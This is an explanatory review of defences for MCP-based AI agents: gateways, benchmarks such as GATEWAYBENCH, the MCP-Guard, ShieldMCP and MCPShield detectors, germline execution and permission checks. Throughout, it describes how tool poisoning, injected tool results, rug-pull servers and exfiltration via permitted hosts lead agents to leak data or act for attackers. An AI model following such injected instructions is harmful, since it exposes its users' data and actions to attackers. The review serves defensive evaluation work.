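If a request's header names a search but its body asks for a deletion, a gateway that reads only the header would treat the request as a search. According to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, an article about the release candidate, servers reject requests whose header and body don't match. A server that ignores the new headers would still carry out the deletion, so a gateway should compare the header and body itself, as McpVanguard does when the headers are present. Headers don't help with local servers that communicate over standard input and output. They also don't contain the text of an email or a tool result, so a gateway must still read the body to scan for secrets and injected instructions.

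MCP no longer has protocol-level sessions, so a gateway can't approve a client once and trust its later requests. Kale argues that the gateway must now enforce its rules on every request. He adds that long-running tasks need an owner tied to a verified identity, because the tasks can no longer be tied to a session. Servers should also refuse access tokens issued for a different server.

The new design makes single calls easier to check but sequences of calls harder. The gateway has to group related calls by something other than a session number, such as the user's verified identity. If it runs on several machines, they also need a shared record of earlier calls. Otherwise, one machine might handle the call that reads the customer table and another the call that emails it out, and neither would have a record of both.

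The gateway should also inspect the new `input_required` response, which lets a server request more input. Model Context Protocol gives a confirmation or a missing parameter as examples, but a malicious server could ask for a password, so the gateway should scan both the server's question and the user's answer. It should also apply its policy again to the repeated call, because the server may receive more than the arguments an employee approved the first time.

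## Tests of gateways and other runtime defences

Even a gateway that inspects nothing can affect how often attacks succeed, because it determines which tool definitions the model reads. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in seven widely used gateways.

Four of the gateways (AgentCore, Agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX) are what the researchers call flattened gateways, which give the model the definitions of all connected tools at once. The other three (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost) are hierarchical. They start the model with a few discovery tools, which it uses to find the tools a task needs. An agent booking a flight through a flattened gateway starts with the full list, which may contain hundreds of unrelated tools. Through a hierarchical gateway, it might search for "flight booking" and read only the definitions that come back.

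The benchmark has 524 tasks, of which 224 contain no attack. The attack results come from the other 300. The malicious instruction is in the user's own request in 150 of these and reaches the agent through a tool in the other 150. Automatic checks examine the final state of the software to determine whether the user's task or the attack succeeded.

The researchers ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and GPT-5.1 again in a different agent program, OpenClaw. The average results (%) for each type of gateway were:

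| Agent | Flattened: ordinary tasks completed | Flattened: indirect attacks succeeded | Hierarchical: ordinary tasks completed | Hierarchical: indirect attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | 75.3 | 60.5 | 47.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | 87.2 | 47.2 | 85.1 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 86.7 | 42.5 | 71.8 | 15.6 |

The GPT-5.4 row gives the fairest comparison because the agent completed nearly the same number of ordinary tasks with both types of gateway. Indirect attacks succeeded about a third less often with the hierarchical gateways. Attacks in the user's own request succeeded about 44% of the time with both types.

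Each gateway ran the tasks once, so small differences between products mean little. With 150 attacks, chance could shift a score of 38% by about 8 percentage points in either direction. Strata's 33.3% and Enkrypt's 38.0% are only 4.7 points apart.

### Injected tools and injected content

In 102 of the indirect attack tasks, the attacker's text came with an injected tool, much as in tool poisoning. In the other 48, the text was in data that a tool returned, as when a legitimate email tool fetches a malicious message.

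The difference between the two types of gateway came almost entirely from injected tools. With GPT-5.4 and no unrelated tools added, these attacks succeeded 53.9% of the time through flattened gateways and about 31% of the time through hierarchical ones. For injected content, the average success rates were within about 3 percentage points of each other. This fits the gateways' designs, since a hierarchical gateway's search can leave a malicious tool out of the model's context, but both types pass on the results of the tools the model calls.

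The search step does not explain all of the protection either. With GPT-5.4, injected tools succeeded about 20% of the time through Bifrost, 33% through Strata and 41% through Enkrypt, although all three are hierarchical. Bifrost gives the model shortened tool descriptions, and the model must make another request to read the rest. Zheng and colleagues say this shortening hid some of the malicious text. An agent that requested the full description would presumably read that text too.

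The researchers also added up to 1,500 unrelated tools to each task. With GPT-5.4, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 87.2% to 83.3% through flattened gateways but did not decline through hierarchical ones. The text the model had to read per turn rose from 8,300 to 233,300 tokens (the units in which models process text) through flattened gateways, and from 9,100 to 12,600 through hierarchical ones. Flattened gateways were faster with no extra tools, at 20.8 seconds per task against 30.1, but slower with 1,500, at 64.1 seconds against 38.7. An organisation with hundreds of tools and a capable model may therefore choose a hierarchical gateway to save time and money, and also get the lower attack rate.

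### Low scores from a failing agent

With the Enkrypt gateway, GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK had its lowest indirect attack success rate, 11.3%, but completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks. The model often skipped the search and called tools by names it had made up. The low attack rate came from poor use of tools, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B in MCP Security Bench.

GPT-5.4 could follow Enkrypt's search steps and completed 86.7% of ordinary tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time. The attack success rate more than tripled once the agent worked properly, even though the gateway was the same.

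Bifrost had a similar problem with GPT-5.1. Bifrost requires the model to call tools by writing short Python programs, and GPT-5.1 often put line breaks in the wrong places, so the programs did not run. The averages for hierarchical gateways with GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK are therefore poor evidence that these gateways protect against attacks.

### Default settings without a test of inspection

The researchers ran all seven gateways with their default settings and studied how each one presented tools to the model. They did not compare results with content filters on and off, or test whether a gateway would detect a changed tool definition or a secret in a call's arguments. Enkrypt's tool listings included guardrail settings, so at least one product had protective features that the benchmark did not evaluate.

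The 30.9% attack success rate therefore does not measure how often gateways that inspect traffic fail. It also does not show how well a gateway would handle delayed activation, because the attacks were present from the start of each task. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), which studies servers that turn malicious after a period of good behaviour, argues that several gateways and containers control access without examining content. These will pass on a malicious server's manipulated results if the server stays within its permissions.

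### MCP-Guard: patterns and a classifier

The similarly named MCP-Guard, ShieldMCP and MCPShield do examine content. All three are different from MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's tool for confining a server's process.

*MCP-Guard* (2025) reports separate results for the first two of the system's three stages, its fixed patterns and its trained classifier. The tests used a collection of attacks and harmless items called MCP-AttackBench:

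| Stages used | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 74.55% | 55.63% |
| Trained classifier | 96.01% | 95.06% |
| Both | 95.92% | 94.97% |

The fixed patterns had a precision of 97.67% and a recall of 38.89%, so few of their alarms were false, but they missed most attacks. Adding them to the classifier made the results very slightly worse. Their advantage is speed, because most of the pattern checks took less than a millisecond and the system can stop an obvious attack without running the classifier.

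The two stages together took 49.12 milliseconds. This does not include the final stage, a language model, so uncertain cases would take longer.

Training a general-purpose version of the classifier on MCP-AttackBench raised its accuracy from 65.37% to 96.01%. The researchers presumably kept the test items out of the training set, but items from one collection tend to resemble each other, so accuracy against attacks from another source could be considerably lower.

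The two stages together caught an estimated 94% of malicious items, which made up about 41% of the test set, and wrongly flagged about 2.7% of harmless ones. These estimates are calculated from the other figures and assume that they all describe the same test set.

### ShieldMCP and MCPShield

Yergattikar tested ShieldMCP with five language models. Without it, tool poisoning succeeded in 74% of attempts and prompt injection through tool results in 47%. With it, those rates fell to below 9% and 6%, respectively. ShieldMCP added less than 120 milliseconds to the median tool call. The headline results do not include the number of attacks tested or a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because a defence can always stop more attacks if it also blocks more harmless calls. Yergattikar acknowledges a tension between security and the agent's usefulness.

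Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, a different team from the one that measured authentication on remote servers, report both kinds of error. Their system works on the agent's side and checks a local server in three steps:

1. Before the server receives any real data, the agent makes mock calls with invented arguments, and a language model judges whether the results fit the tool's description.
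2. When the agent calls the server for real, the server runs in a guarded environment that restricts its access to files and network addresses and records what it does.
3. After several calls, a language model periodically compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

In tests with six models and 76 malicious servers, attacks failed an average of 10.05% of the time without MCPShield and 95.30% of the time with it.

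The mock calls made before use caught only 2.4% to 55% of rug-pull servers, depending on the model. Monitoring during real calls caught a further 35% to 58%, and the later comparison caught between 1% and 27%. In the other five groups of attacks, the mock calls alone caught more than 80% of malicious servers in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and attack group.

The paper's abstract claims that MCPShield avoids false alarms, but its results show this for only some models. The average share of harmless servers that the system wrongly flagged was:

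| Model | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.21% |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.53% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 12.06% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.41% |

With DeepSeek V3.2, MCPShield stopped every attack in five of the six groups, but it also flagged nearly one in five harmless servers, so some of its success may have come from flagging servers too readily. With Gemini 3 Flash, it stopped almost as many attacks and raised far fewer false alarms. The test probably included only about 17 harmless servers, since the highest and lowest false-alarm rates for five of the six models are multiples of 1/17.

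Zhou and colleagues estimate that the check takes about as long as a few ordinary interactions with the server and uses roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as normal use. They do not give the delay in milliseconds. An organisation that keeps using the same server can spread this overhead over many calls. The method suits local servers best, and the researchers leave better support for remote ones to future work.

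### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Malicious items make up a large part of these test sets but probably a tiny part of an organisation's traffic, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct in real use than in the tests. The same problem affects the scanner Connor in public marketplaces.

Suppose that an organisation's agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 10 are malicious. An inspector detects 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The expected results are:

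| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious calls | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

`precision = 9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.9%`

There are about 1,000 false alarms for 9.5 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. At three minutes each, a person would need about 50 hours to review them all.

An inspector that blocks every flagged call without asking anyone saves the time it would take to ask, but it interrupts people's work. If an agent makes 20 harmless calls during a task, and each independently has a 1% chance of being blocked, about 18% of such tasks will have at least one call blocked. The agent may find another way to complete the task, or it may fail.

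At their estimated rates, MCP-Guard's first two stages would raise about 2,700 false alarms and 9.4 correct ones, but in MCP-Guard's own test set about 96% of the alarms were correct.

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch an average of 0.5 more malicious calls, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would cut false alarms from about 1,000 to 10. A published test of an inspector is therefore hard to use without a false-alarm rate. That rate should be measured on a large sample of ordinary calls, because 100 harmless calls are too few to distinguish reliably between 1% and 0.01%.

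These calculations apply less to MCPShield because it judges servers, and an organisation has far fewer of those. If it wrongly flagged 3% of 50 approved servers, someone would have to look at one or two.

### Data sent to permitted destinations

Some defences don't need to recognise malicious text. They restrict where a server can send data, or which data it receives.

Aun and colleagues tested MCPGuard-Dynamic with the signed text-reading tool that kept data from earlier calls. In its strongest configuration, it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host in all three trials. But when the tool added the stolen data to a request to its permitted text-recognition service, the data got out in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. The researchers acknowledge that the product worked as designed, because it controls which hosts a process can contact and does not promise to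 check which documents each request contains.

They also used a language model to generate malicious versions of a note-reading tool. A list of permitted hosts stopped all 71 versions that tried to send the note to an attacker's own host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one.

Their alternative, germline execution, limits the data available to the tool's code during each call. Suppose that an agent gives the tool an invoice to read, along with a salary sheet for reference. The text-recognition service may see financial records but not personnel records. The call then works like this:

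1. The system has already loaded the tool into a clean process, the germline, that never receives user data.
2. A trusted program called the broker makes a copy of that process for the text-recognition service and gives it only the invoice.
3. The tool runs in this copy, and the broker sends its request to the service.
4. The broker makes a second copy, with both documents, to produce the answer for the agent. It does not deliver any requests from this copy to the service.
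5. The broker destroys each copy after use, so the tool can't keep the documents for a later call.

Hidden code still runs in both copies, but it can't send the salary data to the service because only the copy without that data can reach the service.

The main experiment ran 51 attack cases three times each, a total of 153 runs for each defence. The researchers planted unique markers in the protected documents and searched everything that left the system for them:

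| Defence | Runs with a detected disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher's key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, with sensitivity labels on tool results | 108 | 70.6% |
| Labels and confinement to permitted files and hosts | 51 | 33.3% |
| Labels, confinement and a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with all data in one copy | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

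A fresh process prevented most of the leaks because it removed anything the tool had kept from earlier calls. Some leaks remained, so separating the documents within a call also matters.

The zero does not establish a general rate, because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and repeated each one three times. Even if the 51 cases had been a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The search could also miss data in an encoding it did not recognise. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that a destination cannot receive data it is not allowed to see, whatever the tool's code does. The proof depends on five assumptions:

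- The operating system, the broker, the signature checks and the data labels are correct.
- Each copy can communicate only through the broker. The proof does not cover information that a tool signals through the timing of its requests.
- The clean process contains no user data.
- Tool names and call arguments are not secret. Confidential material has to travel separately, as a labelled item.
- The broker labels each reply from an outside service as if it could contain anything that the service was allowed to receive.

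For the labels to be correct, someone has to decide which documents are sensitive and which services may receive them. The fourth assumption may be harder to meet in everyday use, because agents often put text from private documents directly into a call's arguments.

Germline execution protects only against data being sent to the wrong destination. It doesn't stop a tool from deleting files through a permitted service. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp either, because the hidden recipient was part of a permitted request to Postmark.

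Users cannot copy a remote server's process, so the system has to rely on labelling the server's results cautiously. In one test, the system blocked three public posts by a harmless remote tool under cautious labels, compared with one under ordinary labels.

Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call that needed three took 97.3. In the researchers' session of harmless calls, 31 of 33 needed one copy, but other organisations' calls may need more. The researchers also tested four unmodified official MCP servers, whose median times per call were 1.2 to 18.4 milliseconds without germline execution and 39.0 to 110.3 with it.

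### Permission checks and their cost

A simpler control checks whether the caller has permission for the exact action and target of each call. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, compared two systems that do this. One is a gateway with an access-control list, which specifies who may do what to which resource. The other, Liu's own Handle Capability Protocol (HCP), also keeps a detailed record of each task and can give the agent a handle in place of a confidential document, so the agent can pass the document on without reading it.

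Both systems blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Liu built the cases around properties that both systems were meant to enforce, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software meets its specification.

Liu also ran 24 simulated office tasks with live models. Without controls, a DeepSeek model carried out the attacker's goal four times. It attempted seven harmful calls in four sessions under the access list and three in one session under HCP, and the controls blocked all ten.

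A GPT model received the malicious text in 141 of 144 sessions but never attempted the attack, so its results provide no evidence about blocking.

The controls also denied 40 calls that were not aimed at the attacker's goal. In 13 sessions, the agent failed a task that it completed in the matching session without the controls. Liu based the permissions on one correct solution to each task, so an agent could exceed them by choosing a different meeting title or channel name.

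Like a list of permitted hosts, both systems delivered a secret to any permitted file or web address if the agent had read it and put it into an ordinary argument. A stricter rule, which refused outgoing data after the agent had read a secret, stopped this leak but also blocked an unrelated note. Handles stopped the leak and let the note through, but could not protect a secret the agent already knew. When a secret's label was missing or wrong, every system Liu tested released the secret.

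These permission checks added little time to copying a file through an MCP server, which took 2.28 milliseconds without them. The access list added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds, and HCP added 0.26 to 0.31. HCP's records increased memory use by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 workflows, compared with 0.7 megabytes for the access list.

*ACLE-MCP* (2026) describes a gate that checks permissions before each call to a remote tool. With the gate, 95% of permitted requests finished within 15.34 milliseconds, compared with 12.20 for ordinary OAuth checks. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) estimates a much longer delay, 100 to 500 milliseconds per call, for a plain proxy that inspects nothing. That estimate is rough, because average running times with the proxy ranged from 22 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower than without it.

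The measurements come from different machines and cover different work, so they indicate only the general size of each delay:

| Defence | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Access list, in Liu's test | 0.03 to 0.10 ms added |
| HCP | 0.26 to 0.31 ms added |
| Permission gate in *ACLE-MCP* | About 3 ms added at the 95th percentile |
| First two stages of *MCP-Guard* | 49.12 ms |
| ShieldMCP | Under 120 ms added at the median |
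| Germline execution, one copy | 10 to 49 ms for the whole call |

For most agents, the model takes far longer than any of these checks. The proxy study gives 2 to 15 seconds as the typical time for a model turn. An extra 120 milliseconds on each of 20 calls would add 2.4 seconds to a task that probably takes at least 40 seconds. Delay is therefore a weaker objection to inspection than false alarms, unless the inspector has to use a language model to check many of the calls.

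### Self-testing and small samples

MCP-Guard, ShieldMCP, MCPShield, germline execution and HCP were all tested by their own designers, who know which attacks their system can stop and can adjust it until it does well on the cases they have chosen. The designers also set up the competing products. Aun and colleagues, for example, wrote the policies that MCPGuard-Dynamic ran under. Publishing the policies and attack cases would let others check these choices.

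GatewayBench avoids much of this problem by testing other companies' products, but it does not test inspection. *MCPSecBench* includes two defences that other teams built, MCIP-Guardian and Firewalled Agentic Networks, so that researchers can test them against the same attacks. Such comparisons are still uncommon. *MCP-DPT* notes that benchmarks mostly measure whether attacks work and rarely show which existing defences would stop them.

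A perfect score on a small sample is less conclusive than it looks. Three of MCPShield's six attack groups contained ten servers each. A defence that failed against a quarter of such servers would still stop all ten about 6% of the time. Repeating the test on the same servers shows whether the result is stable, but not whether it applies to other servers.

Any of these defences may also perform worse against attackers who study it and change their methods.
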